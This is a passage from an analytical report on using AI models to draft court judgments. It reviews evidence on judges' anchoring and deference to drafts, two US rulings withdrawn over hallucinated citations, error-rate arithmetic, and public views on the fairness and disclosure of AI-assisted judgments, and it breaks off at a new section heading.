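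The single platform that China's top court wants would remove this difference between courts. It would also give every court the same draft sentence of 27 months, leaving no court outside the system for comparison. The top court could keep a comparison by having judges in each region decide a random sample of cases without seeing a recommendation. If judges began to sentence rural defendants or first-time thieves differently in these cases than in the rest, someone could investigate whether the judges or the system had erred.

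Even a court that uses a single AI system may decide like cases differently when the system is updated. If a Wyoming court had replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5, the model's answer would have reversed in every version of the car accident case. The new answers would have been correct. But if the judge had followed both models, a woman injured in Nebraska would have received $250,000 a week before the switch, and the next woman with the same injuries would have received $750,000 after it.

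## Whether judges defer to the draft

An AI draft can change the result of a case only if the judge follows it. In experiments, wrong AI advice has led people into errors they would otherwise have avoided, and asking them to decide before seeing the advice protected them only for a while. American judges, by contrast, often overrule software's risk scores in bail and sentencing cases. But overruling a draft judgment takes more work, because the judge has to write something else.

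### Two routes to a wrong judgment

The main danger of starting from a draft is anchoring. In the loan case, the judge might open a draft that treats Mr Li's 30,000 yuan as the price of a scooter, check it against the file, and find that the neighbour's statement fits. If she had started with the file, she might have noticed first that nobody produced any papers for the sale. Even a draft with no false sentences can mislead her, because she reads the file looking for support for a sale.

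Judge-first drafting risks an "echo of bias", in which machine-written reasons could turn a judge's hunch, such as that a transfer was a repayment, into a firm conclusion. Liu and Li base this theory on behavioural research, and Liu attributes the risk to convenience. "It's pretty easy to direct the model to write anything you want," he says in HKU Bulletin's *Technology in the Courtroom* (2025). A judge who writes less may also think less thoroughly.

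Better models should reduce the danger that judges accept a wrong result, because fewer drafts will propose one. But they may also write more convincing reasons for a judge's own mistaken view. If Liu and Li are right, this second problem will last as long as judges decide cases before the model drafts the reasons.

The theory still lacks firm support. Liu and Li ran an experiment with real judges and describe the evidence from it as "mixed". Courts therefore have a reason to watch for hardening, but they can't assume it happens or that it is large.

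A test of the theory would have to separate the effect of machine-written reasons from the effect of having already decided. Researchers could ask every judge to decide the same case, then have half write their own reasons and give the other half reasons written by a model. All the judges would then see late evidence against their decision, such as a receipt for the scooter. If the judges with machine-written reasons changed their minds less often, the reasons would have made them less willing to reconsider. If both groups were equally unwilling, the cause would be the early decision, and banning AI from the reasons would not help.

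### Wrong advice before and after a judgment

Anchoring by an AI is easier to demonstrate, at least in people who are not judges. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to judge three criminal cases: a homicide, a threat and a trespass. Each case came with seven witness statements, all pointing towards guilt or all towards innocence. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

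One group saw the rating first, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgment. The other group judged first, then saw the rating and confirmed or changed it. People could answer high, medium or low.

| Experiment 1 (Agudo and colleagues) | AI rating first | Own judgment first |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: own judgment correct | 36.8% | 66.2% |
| AI wrong: correct when confirming or changing the rating | 34.2% | 43.2% |
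| AI right: own judgment correct in both cases | 63.2% | 35.1% |

Seeing a wrong rating before judging reduced the share of correct answers from about two thirds to 36.8%. But among people who judged first, only 43.2% gave the right answer after they saw the wrong rating. The groups were small, so the difference between 36.8% and 43.2% could easily be chance.

Most of those who answered wrongly did not adopt the AI's answer. Of the 150 shown the wrong rating, 25 accepted it and 67 chose "medium". Some of the 67 would have been unsure anyway, but the fall from 66.2% suggests that the AI's rating made others doubt a correct answer. A court can't choose a middle option when it decides guilt, but it can when it decides an amount of money, as the judge in the loan case did over costs.

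In the second experiment, Agudo and colleagues made the cases easier by removing the ambiguous statements. They asked 260 Spanish speakers from several countries to rate guilt from 0 to 100 in nine cases, three of which had a wrong AI rating. When the statements pointed to innocence but the AI's rating did not, people who judged before seeing the rating averaged 18, and people who saw it first averaged 28. When the statements pointed to guilt but the rating did not, the averages were 80 and 71. In both situations, the wrong rating moved people by about ten points, even though the correct answer was clear.

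Once again, deciding first did not protect the last step. When shown wrong ratings, about three in ten people in each group got all three cases right. Correct ratings made no clear difference to people's own judgments this time, so the benefit in the last row of the table may not be reliable.

These results support judge-first drafting more than the final scores suggest. In Shenzhen's usual workflow, the judge enters a result and the model writes in its favour, so she does not see a contrary verdict in the draft. She would see one in a deviation warning if it appeared after she had written her judgment. A judge who was right about the scooter could read the warning and change her mind, much as the participants did. The experiments do not test whether reading reasons for a view makes a judge hold it more firmly, because no participant received a page of argument for the answer they had just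 given.

### When a judge and an AI disagree

Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025), in *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, found no sign that people follow an AI because they think it knows better than a human expert. They ran two experiments in Japan, where citizens sit with professional judges and help to choose the sentence. They recruited 1,735 people for the first and 1,731 for the second. Each person read about a murder and chose a sentence on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison).

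Every participant also received two recommendations, one from an experienced judge and one from an AI trained on a large body of case law. For half the participants, the judge recommended prison and the AI recommended a suspended sentence. For the other half, the recommendations were swapped. The participants' sentences did not lean towards either adviser's recommendation.

The facts of the case mattered far more. In the first experiment, the average was 3.4 for a woman who killed a husband who regularly beat her, and 5.2 for one who killed her chronically ill husband because she was fed up with him. Watamura and colleagues had expected people to trust the human judge more in the sympathetic cases, on the theory that software can't understand suffering. The results did not support that either.

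More than half of the participants failed at least one question that checked whether they had read the case, which left 787 people for analysis in one experiment and 860 in the other. More importantly, nobody judged a case without recommendations. If the two advisers influenced people equally, their effects would cancel out, and the result would look the same as if everyone had ignored both. The experiments are good evidence that people do not rank an AI above a judge, but poor evidence of how a draft influences a judge who has only that one recommendation and hears nobody argue for the other side.

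### Risk scores and finished drafts

Judges have used software for years to score how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing or commit another crime. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the mostly American research on these scores and finds that judges often override them. In the first randomised trial in real courts, which covered 1,891 cases, judges who saw the score followed its recommendation 70% of the time. Their decisions were neither more nor less accurate than those of judges who did not see it.

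Even the 70% overstates the score's influence, because judges would have agreed with many of the recommendations without seeing them. In Virginia, a sentencing tool's effect shrank over time, whereas growing automation bias would have increased it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest that judges over-rely on these tools.

Judges can override an algorithm often without checking it well. One study in the review covered 62 judges and found that some did better than the algorithm when they overrode it, apparently because they used facts that the software lacked, such as aggravating circumstances. Others did worse, and were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, although this did little to predict who would cause trouble.

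Officials elsewhere have deferred more. In Catalonia, staff who use a program called RisCanvi to assess prisoners disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, according to figures that Agudo and colleagues cite, though only about two in ten of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. Much of the agreement may be about prisoners the program correctly rates as low-risk. But staff also see the program's rating on the screen where they confirm or modify it, so they never have to form a view of their own. The confirmations in the Shenzhen guide have a similar weakness.

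Dyevre and Shahvaroughi leave document generation out of their review, and a draft judgment differs from a score in ways that could affect deference. A bail judge who sees a score of 6 still has to choose the conditions herself, while a judge who receives a complete draft can finish the case by agreeing with it. If she disagrees with the draft about the scooter, she has to change the findings, the reasons, the sum and perhaps the costs.

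The extra work of correcting a draft probably encourages judges to defer to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took more effort, and also when they had a more favourable view of AI. Labelling data is dull work with little at stake, so judges may be more conscientious than the participants were, but they are also busier.

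A draft also contains dozens of statements, and a judge can defer to some while rejecting others. She may overturn the draft's finding on the scooter and still adopt its account of who said what. Anyone who counted only how often judges change the result would class her as independent. An anchor can be a bare number, which doesn't look like anyone's reasoning. The lawyer Tom Martin argues in *The AI Law Professor* that an AI draft is an especially seductive anchor because it looks exactly like a lawyer's work.

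A draft is safer than a risk score in one respect, because the judge can check a sentence about a bank record against the record itself, whereas a score of 6 gives her nothing to look up. Whether she does depends on her time and on how the software presents its sources. On balance, the American findings on scores are weak reassurance about drafts. Shanghai's prosecutors found it hard to depart even from a number, and judges in the Pakistan experiment used about a fifth of their prompts to hand over part of the judging, though no system had proposed a result first.

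### Two federal rulings withdrawn in 2025

Checking failed altogether in two American federal cases. Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey had ruled in a securities suit involving the drug company CorMedix, and Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi had paused enforcement of a state law restricting diversity programmes in public schools and universities. Both withdrew their rulings after litigants pointed out errors, according to ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*.

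An intern in Judge Neals's chambers had used ChatGPT for legal research, and the ruling contained quotations that did not exist in the cases it cited. In Mississippi, a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Bloomberg Law (2025) reports that the order referred to parties, allegations and quotations unrelated to the case. The order also misquoted state law.

Judge Wingate explained that his drafts normally go through several levels of review, including citation-checking software, but that this early draft had gone onto the court's public record by mistake. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025) prints extracts from both judges' letters. FedScoop reports that Judge Neals's ruling also went out before review. The Washington Times (2025) reports that both judges had signed their rulings. If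 both reports are right, each judge signed a ruling that had not been through his chambers' own checks.

The two rulings are therefore strong evidence that human review can fail to happen, but weaker evidence that judges defer to what they read. The intern and the clerk better fit the description of automation bias, since they had the AI's output in front of them and passed it on. We also can't tell from these cases how common such failures are. The office that administers the federal courts does not systematically track them, and about a third of federal judges in the survey by Jaitley and colleagues let their staff use AI tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds* (2026).

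Both judges have since tightened their procedures. Judge Wingate requires a second, independent review of every draft, with a printed copy of each cited case attached, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Printing the cases will reveal any that do not exist, but only a reviewer who knew the file could have noticed a person who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Judge Neals now has a written ban on clerks and interns drafting with AI, as well as several levels of review. His intern had already broken a chambers policy against AI, so the new review will probably help more than the ban.

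Lawyers on the losing side had good reason to check the quotations in these two cases. But many litigants have no lawyer, and some never appear in court. When a defendant doesn't respond, the court can enter a default judgment, and any mistake in it may never be noticed.

### How many errors a judge has to catch

Judges also make mistakes without AI, so a court should compare the errors that remain after judges revise AI drafts with the errors it made before using AI. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 default judgments in debt cases from the Superior Court of Los Angeles, all of which people had reviewed by hand. Of these, 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment, such as a claim filed too late, and 10% had a different type of error that should have led to a smaller award.

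Now take an invented court where judges working alone reach the wrong result in 5% of cases. The court introduces AI drafts that are wrong in 6%. The judges who revise them catch some of the errors, but they also spoil 1% of the drafts that were right. In 1,000 cases, the AI produces 60 wrong drafts and 940 right ones, and the judges turn about nine of the right ones into wrong judgments. The total is:

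wrong judgments = 60 × (1 − share of errors caught) + 9.4

| What judges do with the drafts | Wrong judgments in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Work without drafts | 50 |
| Sign every draft unread | 60 |
| Catch a tenth of the errors | 63 |
| Catch about a third (32%) | 50 |
| Catch half | 39 |
| Catch nine tenths | 15 |

If its judges catch about a third of the errors in the AI drafts, the court issues as many wrong judgments as it did without them. If they catch half, the system prevents 11 wrong judgments in every 1,000 cases, although its drafts are worse than the judges' own work. If they catch only a tenth, the court does worse than before, and slightly worse than if the judges had signed without reading. Light revision can do more harm than none, because a judge who makes a few changes on instinct may spoil more good drafts than she repairs bad ones. In this court, she has to catch about one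 error in six before her revisions prevent more wrong judgments than they cause.

The share of errors that judges must catch for the court to break even depends heavily on how often the drafts are wrong. If 10% of drafts were wrong, judges would have to catch 59% of the errors. If only 4% were wrong, the court would break even without judges catching any.

Judges may check less as the drafts improve. Suppose the court upgrades its model and the share of wrong drafts falls from 6% to 4%. The judges notice that the system is nearly always right, and the share of errors they catch falls from half to a tenth. The court now gives about 46 wrong judgments in 1,000, up from 39, although a test of the model alone would show an improvement.

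This calculation covers draft-first drafting. Judge-first drafting can also add errors, if judges notice fewer of their own mistakes when they don't write the reasons. Suppose judges leave the hearing with the wrong result in mind in 70 cases out of 1,000, and writing their own reasons leads them to correct 20, leaving 50 wrong judgments. If they correct only five after reading a model's reasons, 65 wrong judgments remain, even if every sentence the model wrote was accurate. Liu and Li's evidence is mixed, so it does not settle whether judges would make that many fewer corrections, or any fewer.

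### Deciding first and arguing the other side

The simplest remedy for anchoring is to have the judge commit to a decision before she sees anything from the software. Agudo and colleagues cite two other experiments with encouraging results. In one, people who estimated a defendant's risk both before and after seeing an algorithm's assessment were more accurate than those who saw the assessment first. In the other, which involved choosing food, people who answered before seeing the advice did better when it was wrong, though some still followed it.

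Maritza Dominguez Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, suggests ways to build this into software. In *Invisible Judgments* (Dominguez Braswell, 2026), she imagines a system that prompts the judge to state the issue in her own words, then shows her version beside the parties'. If the judge in the loan case has written almost exactly what Ms Chen's lawyer wrote, she may have anchored on the lawyer's framing. The system would also record her first inclination and show it again at the end. If her final view matches it exactly, she should ask herself whether she tested it.

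Dominguez Braswell warns that a badly designed prompt could harden a judge's first instinct, which is the danger that Liu and Li describe. A judge who has typed "repayment" into a box has a position to defend. The entry would do less harm if the judge also had to name the best evidence on the other side, as in "Repayment, but I can't yet explain the neighbour", because that leaves a question open.

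Judge Schlegel argues in *When the Tool Shapes the Thinking* that using AI before reading the record and hearing argument can quietly magnify confirmation bias. By that standard, Shenzhen's system is used too early, because it summarises the file before the hearing.

To keep a judge's initial view from hardening, courts could have the system argue the other side. After the judge enters "repayment", it would show her the strongest argument for a sale before writing any reasons. But most judges are right most of the time. In the invented court they are right in 950 cases out of 1,000, so a system that always opposed them would argue for the wrong result 950 times. If it led them to correct a fifth of their 50 errors but also talked them out of just 1% of their correct decisions, it would remove ten errors and add nine or ten.

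The counter-argument improves the court's decisions overall only if it is more than 19 times as likely to change a wrong decision as a right one. That standard is hard for advice from a fluent model to meet, given how many people in Spain abandoned a correct judgment after a one-line rating. But those people had no reasons or sources to check, and a judge would.

Courts can lower the standard that counter-arguments must meet by using them only where the judge is unsure. Suppose she marks 100 cases as close and would get 30 of them wrong. The counter-argument then has to be only about two and a half times as likely to change a wrong decision as a right one. It would also help to give the judge questions rather than conclusions, as Dominguez Braswell prefers. The judge would have to check the file to answer "Which document shows that this was a repayment?", whereas a polished judgment for Ms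 Chen would be a second text that could persuade the judge.

### Planted errors

A court could test whether its judges catch a third of errors by planting some in their drafts. The software would alter a few drafts, for example by changing the date of Mr Li's transfer, and record whether the judge corrected the error. The software would have to stop the judgment from leaving the court until someone removed the planted error, or the court could run the test on copies of closed cases.

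Planting errors in drafts could keep judges alert, since any draft might contain one. It would also show judges where they tend to miss the system's mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists accurate expectations of a system's performance among the possible remedies for automation bias. Schlegel recommends a gentler way for judges to form these expectations, by starting with issues where they already know the answer.

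The test would give only a rough estimate of how often any single judge catches errors. Zheng reports 744 cases a year per judge in Shenzhen, so planting an error in one draft in 50 would give each judge about 15 a year. If a judge caught five of them, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 12% and 62%. Seventy judges together would receive about 1,000 planted errors, enough to estimate the court's rate to within three percentage points. Courts should therefore publish the figure for the whole court, which would also make it harder for superiors to use the test as one more way to supervise individuals.

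The choice of planted errors also matters. A wrong date is easy to plant, but it is also easy to catch, and judges who know about the test will learn to check dates. Deleting a witness, such as the neighbour, from the summary would be more useful, because the omission can change the result without making any sentence in the draft look wrong.

### Citations and time for review

Better presentation can make errors easier to catch. Worledge and colleagues built the Los Angeles court an assistant that checks a request for default judgment against seven legal requirements. For each requirement, it gives a recommendation and highlights the supporting quotation or table in the original filing. In a controlled trial with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9% faster. On requirements that took a lot of searching, errors fell by as much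 as 62%.

The assistant's design follows earlier research on explanations, which found that people relied more on an AI's wrong advice when it explained the advice in free-flowing prose, and less when it pointed them to evidence they could check. The reasons in a draft judgment are mostly free-flowing prose, so a court would benefit from having the software link each statement of fact to a page in the file.

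Links help only with what the draft includes. The Los Angeles assistant is also a checklist, which can expose a gap because each requirement needs an answer even if the filings contain nothing on it. In the loan case, an entry for "evidence that a sale took place" would prompt the judge to look for the neighbour. But the trial tested fixed requirements in uncontested cases, and the law students' results may not carry over to deciding whether the neighbour is telling the truth.

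These remedies work only if judges have time to use them. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted diagnosis in pathology, found that people anchored on the AI's suggestions and that time pressure made this anchoring stronger. People with more professional experience relied on the AI less. Senior judges may likewise defer less to a draft, but they may also reject good advice as a result.

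In Los Angeles, the court's research attorneys spend an average of four minutes on each default request, while the research assistants who carried out the audit needed 14. The court receives up to 30,000 such requests a year, so an extra ten minutes on each would take about 5,000 hours, the work of roughly two and a half more full-time reviewers. The students' trial suggests that the assistant could shorten a careful review by about a quarter, to ten or eleven minutes, which doesn't support keeping the limit at four.

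## Whether people accept AI-drafted judgments as fair

People usually rate a human judge as fairer than an AI judge, but they seem to object much less when a human judge decides with help from AI. There seems to be no published experiment in which people rate a judgment that AI drafted and a judge revised. The evidence comes from studies of AI judges, AI advice to judges and AI legal research.

### What people look for in a court

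Procedural justice is the fairness of how a court reaches a decision, not of the decision itself. *Public Perceptions of Judges’ Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making* (Fine, Berthelot and Marsh, 2025) summarises earlier research showing that a fair procedure makes people more willing to accept a result that goes against them. People want a neutral judge, respectful treatment, an explanation and a chance to give their side.

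If an AI drafts the judgment in the loan case, Mr Li still gets to tell the judge that the 30,000 yuan was a repayment. But the legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought a hearing mattered because the parties take part in the decision by offering proof and argument, as Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia explain in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022). If the system's summary drops Mr Li's best argument and the judge works from the summary, Mr Li has spoken but hasn't taken part in the decision. In Caixin Global's *China's Top Court Draws Red Line on AI in Courtrooms* (2026), Li Bin, a senior partner at a Beijing law firm, also wants judges to go through the details of a case themselves and not rely only on AI summaries.

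AI could make a court more neutral by leaving less room for favouritism, or less neutral by repeating biases from past judgments. Whether a litigant feels respected depends largely on believing that somebody paid attention to the case.

AI drafting affects the explanation most. The law on repayment may well be clearer in a model's draft than in a tired judge's, which would help Mr Li. But he also reads the reasons to find out whether the judge understood him, and reasons she didn't write are poor evidence of that.

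### AI in place of the judge

Chen and colleagues gave a large sample of Americans short descriptions of a consumer dispute, a bail decision and a criminal sentence. They varied whether the judge was a human or an AI, whether there was a hearing, and whether people could understand how the judge had reached the decision. Participants rated the human judge as fairer than the AI judge. They rated both kinds of judge as fairer when there was a hearing and when the decision was understandable.

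HKU Bulletin's *The Appeal of Machine Justice* reports that an AI judge offering both a hearing and an explanation seemed as fair to people as a human judge offering neither. That is a low standard, since few people would want such a human judge. Chen also warns in the article that people's beliefs can be wrong, so a machine procedure that seems fair could still be unfair.

Participants seem to have preferred human judges mainly because they expected them to be more accurate and thorough. Whether the judge understood the litigant's position mattered less. This analysis was exploratory, but if people do value human judges for their thoroughness, a judge's signature on an AI draft will not reassure anyone who suspects that she skimmed the file.

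Other studies of full automation have mostly found that people prefer human judges. *Perceptions of Justice By Algorithms* asked 608 Americans to imagine taking their divorce to a human or an algorithmic judge, and they trusted the human more. A 2024 American study by Kim and Peng found a general aversion to AI judges, according to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes. But in a Dutch experiment that Watamura and colleagues cite, 958 people rated automated decisions in some important judicial matters as more useful than those of human experts.

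Grolleau, Mungan and Mzoughi (2024), in *Perceptions of Justice*, found no clear difference in how fair people considered punishments from a judge and from an AI. They told 209 people that either a judge or an AI program had punished someone for leaving dog waste on a public road or for starting a forest fire. On a seven-point scale, the average fairness rating was 5.2 for the judge's punishments and 5.0 for the AI's. However, participants rated the punishment, not the procedure, and a sample that small could easily miss a modest gap.

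### A human judge with AI help

The experiment by Fine and colleagues comes closer to the situation in Shenzhen, because in one version a judge used both AI and her own expertise. They recruited 1,800 Americans, with equal numbers of Black, Hispanic and White participants. Half read about a bail decision and half about a sentence. Depending on the version, the judge relied only on her own expertise, consulted an AI tool as well, or relied entirely on the tool. Participants picked words to describe what they had read, and the researchers added a point for each positive word and subtracted one for each negative word.

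| Average rating (Fine and colleagues) | Judge alone | Judge and AI tool | Judge relies entirely on tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedural justice, 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.35 | 3.21 |
| Legitimacy, 1 to 5 | 3.32 | 3.24 | 3.14 |
| Word score | 7.20 | 5.59 | 1.41 |

Consulting the tool lowered the procedural justice rating by 0.09, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who read about the judge working alone would give a higher rating than the one who read about the judge with the tool only about 55% of the time. Relying entirely on the tool lowered the rating by 0.23. On all three measures, consulting the tool lowered ratings less than half as much as relying on it entirely.

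The five-point scales probably understate the loss. Only one of the four procedural justice questions was about the judge in the story. The other three were about judges in general, such as whether they seldom consider all sides, and one short story is unlikely to change people's views on that. If the answers to those three did not change at all, and the rating is a simple average, the loss on the remaining question was about 0.36 points.

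*The Rule of Law or the Rule of Robots?* reports an experiment in Kenya that found no loss of legitimacy when a computer program, rather than a person, did the legal research for a court ruling. The 2,246 participants were representative of the country by age, gender and region. In one of its four stories, a man rides a motorcycle taxi into a shopping mall, against the rules, to stop a violent attack. The court then rules on his case, "guided by legal research" from either a legal researcher or "a special computer program". Participants rated the legitimacy of rulings at 3.51 out of 5 with the human researcher and 3.49 with the program. The data were about 25 times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one.

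The two experiments' results are compatible because they make different comparisons. Fine and colleagues compared a judge who had AI help with a judge who had no help, whereas the Kenyan judges always had help from a person or a computer program. Perhaps people rate a judge slightly lower for relying on any assistant. If so, AI drafting would reduce acceptance more in England than in American federal courts, where judges already rely on clerks' drafts. The Kenyan wording was also mild. "A special computer program" could mean a search engine, and legal research is further from the decision than writing the reasons.

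In a Lithuanian survey reported in *Algorithms in the court*, Barysė and Sarel (2023) asked 269 people how much automation would best ensure a fair verdict at each of four stages of a judge's work: gathering information, analysing it, choosing a decision and carrying it out. Respondents chose from five levels, ranging from none to full automation. The researchers count writing up the verdict as part of the last stage.

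For gathering information, 40% chose the middle level of automation. At each later stage people wanted about half a level less, and lawyers wanted a further 0.29 of a level less for carrying out the decision. At that stage, more people chose the low level, in which the computer acts after a human approves, than the middle level. The low level resembles judge-first drafting, but the options described carrying out a decision, not writing reasons. The survey also took place in 2021, before most people had seen a computer write convincing text.

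Outside the courts, too, people seem to prefer decisions that combine humans and algorithms. *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2022) examined decisions about policing, school admissions and refugees. People thought purely algorithmic decisions the least fair, but they also had doubts about purely human ones. They gave better ratings to combinations in which humans had a large role.

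All these studies measure what people say about invented cases, which can differ from what they do. *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms* (Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,019 people with experience in policing or law. Respondents expressed doubts about algorithms, but when they predicted whether someone would reoffend, they gave more weight to an algorithm's advice than to an experienced judge's. Litigants can't choose who drafts their judgment, so a court would learn more by checking whether they comply with it. The court could randomly choose which litigants receive an openly AI-drafted judgment, then compare how many in each group pay without a further court order.

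### Evidence from China

The Chinese evidence is older and more general. For *How Will Technology Change the Face of Chinese Justice?*, Chen and Li (2020) surveyed about 1,000 internet users and interviewed more than 100 people seeking legal aid. They conclude that online services and AI could help China's courts achieve their own aims, such as clearing backlogs and encouraging settlements. Judicature International's *How Technology is Changing Justice in China* adds that the technology gave litigants cheaper ways to settle.

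By 2020, software in Chinese courts was drafting the background and procedural history of judgments. But someone who was glad to file a claim by phone then may feel differently about a model drafting the court's reasons for disbelieving her neighbour.

American results may not apply to China, because the two countries have different ideas of a fair procedure. *Why do people choose courts to resolve disputes?*, a study of Chinese citizens, describes a legal tradition that put more weight on just results than on procedure, but argues that procedure now matters to people's trust in courts. *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* (2025) cites a review of guidance from China's top court, in which procedural fairness includes accountability within the courts, consistency and visibility to the public. Courts could meet all three aims even if litigants didn't feel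 that the judge had listened to them.

*Who should be first?* used questionnaires in Mandarin to test whether people's sense of procedural justice depends on who makes the first-round decision on a promotion, AI or human interviewers. Researchers could adapt this design to courts by telling some participants that the judge decided before the AI wrote anything, and others that the judge started from the AI's draft. This would show whether litigants care about the distinction, which matters a lot to the people writing the rules.

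### Whether consistency brings acceptance

Zhang and Xu (2025) argue in *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* that people can become less willing to accept judgments when AI makes like cases come out alike, though supporters of AI drafting often assume the opposite. They reason that a model becomes consistent by standardising, and so neglects the particulars of a case and the different values people bring to it. People therefore welcome AI for technical tasks with clear rules but reject it when a decision calls for judgment.

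The surveys they collect don't establish this. For example, they contrast the 79% of lawyers who use AI tools with a figure of only 35% for trust in judicial decision-making. The first figure measures only use, and their table describes the second as trust in the judicial system, which people can lose for reasons unrelated to AI. None of the surveys measures whether people accept a court's judgments more after being told that it has become more consistent.

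The Kenyan experiment is a better test, though an indirect one. In each story, the court followed either the wording of a rule or its purpose. Participants rated following the purpose as more legitimate in two of the stories, by about 0.8 points. In the other two, including the one about the motorcycle taxi, they rated following the wording as more legitimate, by 0.3 and 0.55 points. A court that always followed the purpose would have been consistent in its method, but would have seemed less legitimate in half the stories than one that followed the wording. These differences are many times larger than the difference between having a human and having a program do the research, so people seem to care more about how a court reads a rule than about who did the research.

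Consistency could still appeal to people who distrust judges' discretion. Kim and Peng found that ethnic and racial minorities in the United States approved of AI judges more than the majority did. Fine and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about Black participants, but their evidence is weaker. Black participants gave judges higher ratings on average across all three versions. When bail and sentencing are combined, the differences in how the groups reacted to AI could easily be due to chance.

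Chen and colleagues' findings suggest why consistency might either raise or lower people's opinion of the procedure. If Mr Li hears that courts treated 95 out of 100 similar transfers the way his judge did, he may take this as a sign that the judgment is accurate. He may also suspect that nobody looked closely at his case. A court that advertises its consistency should therefore also show how it assessed the individual case.

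People may also accept AI without thinking it fair. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), respondents rated AI's fairness at 2.92 out of 5, just below the midpoint, but gave 3.3 to the statement that its benefits outweigh its risks in legal advice and mediation. Ms Chen might likewise accept an AI-drafted judgment if it got her money to her six months sooner, though Mr Li would have less reason to accept it.

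### Telling litigants about AI

Courts mostly use AI without attracting much notice, according to a summary of The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026). Litigants will therefore usually not know that AI drafted a judgment unless the court tells them.

Telling people that a judge used AI probably lowers their trust a little. Fine and colleagues in effect tested disclosure, since everyone who read about the AI tool knew that the judge had used it. Outside the courts, people also tend to trust someone less after learning that they used AI. Knowing that AI wrote a document can also distort how people read it, even if the document is sound. Harasta (2024) worries that a judge who knows that AI wrote a complaint might find it less persuasive and deny a rightful claim. A losing party could likewise dismiss good reasons in a judgment because AI drafted them.

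It is unclear whether judges could offset this by showing confidence in the tool. Fine and colleagues found that participants who thought judges trusted AI were more likely to trust it themselves, and suggest that a judge's endorsement could shape public trust. But participants answered both questions in the same survey, and people who like AI may assume that judges do too.

Courts have good reasons not to disclose that software corrected a judgment's spelling. Judges don't announce which paragraphs a clerk drafted, and a notice might turn people against a sound judgment. These arguments are weaker when AI has summarised the evidence or written the court's reasons, because the parties are well placed to spot a mistake and, if told, would know to look for one.

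Daily Journal's *The invisible co-judge* makes this argument about appeals too, since neither litigants nor appeal courts can examine an influence they can't see. It describes *Ross v. United States*, a 2025 case about a dog left in a hot car, in which a dissenting judge in Washington asked ChatGPT whether it was common knowledge that the heat would harm the dog. Because he disclosed this, the majority could challenge that part of his reasoning. They also used ChatGPT and pointed out that its answers were inconsistent.

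Secrecy about who drafted a decision can also fail. In the South African arbitration that Milo describes, the losing company grew even angrier when it learned that a trainee had written the first draft. If telling every litigant about the AI lowers the average fairness rating by 0.09, as in the American experiment, and finding out by accident lowers a litigant's rating by 0.45, then hiding the AI lowers the average more than disclosing it once over a fifth of litigants find out. The 0.45 figure is a guess, but litigants who lost have the most reason to look for signs of AI.

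On balance, hiding AI's part in drafting a judgment's reasons is hard to defend. If people accepted a judgment only because they didn't know AI had helped draft it, their acceptance would be poor evidence that the procedure was fair. In the South African school case, Justice Opperman objected to a judgment whose origins remain "concealed or obscure", a description that could fit an accurate judgment as well as a faulty one.

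How a court discloses its use of AI may matter as much as whether it does. A notice that reads only "AI assisted with this case" could worry Mr Li without giving him anything to check. A more useful notice would explain that the AI summarised the file, that the judge found the transfer to be a repayment before she asked for a draft, and that she compared the draft with the bank record. One of Fine and colleagues' participants accepted AI "as long as their own expertise and thoughts are the main reasonings" behind judges' decisions. The longer notice addresses that condition, provided the court's records show that the notice is true.

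### Defence lawyers in Shanghai

Shanghai's criminal courts offer little of this openness. According to Wu and Lin, defence lawyers have no access to the 206 system, cannot challenge its algorithms and often do not know that anyone is using it. Prosecutors have publicly funded access. Even defendants who are shown a predicted sentence can't see how the system arrived at it.

This makes some errors almost impossible to challenge. The system uses more than 50 variables, including the suspect's employment history and whether the victim has forgiven him. Suppose a victim has forgiven a thief but the system records that she hasn't, so it recommends 27 months instead of 24. The prosecutor asks for 27, and the judge agrees. The judgment gives ordinary reasons that don't mention the system. The thief's lawyer can still appeal on the ground that 27 months is too long, and can cite lighter sentences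 in published cases, but can't point to the mistake that led to the extra months and may not know that the system recommended a sentence.

If Shanghai's planned drafting software is used with the same secrecy, a lawyer could also have to argue against reasons that a model wrote from a summary she has never seen.

Wu and Lin report that the companies behind such systems claim their algorithms as trade secrets. A similar claim arose in *State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin case about a risk score used in sentencing. Kennedy and colleagues note that the developers were able to keep their code secret. But Loomis at least knew about the score and could contest its use.

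A trade secret might justify withholding the program's code, but not the facts that officials entered about a defendant, the sentence it recommended or the past cases it relied on. If those were in the case file, the thief's lawyer could correct the entry about forgiveness without learning anything about the algorithm. Wu and Lin go further and suggest giving the defence access to the tools themselves. The lawyer could then check whether a corrected entry changes the recommendation.

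### An AI arbitrator that the parties choose

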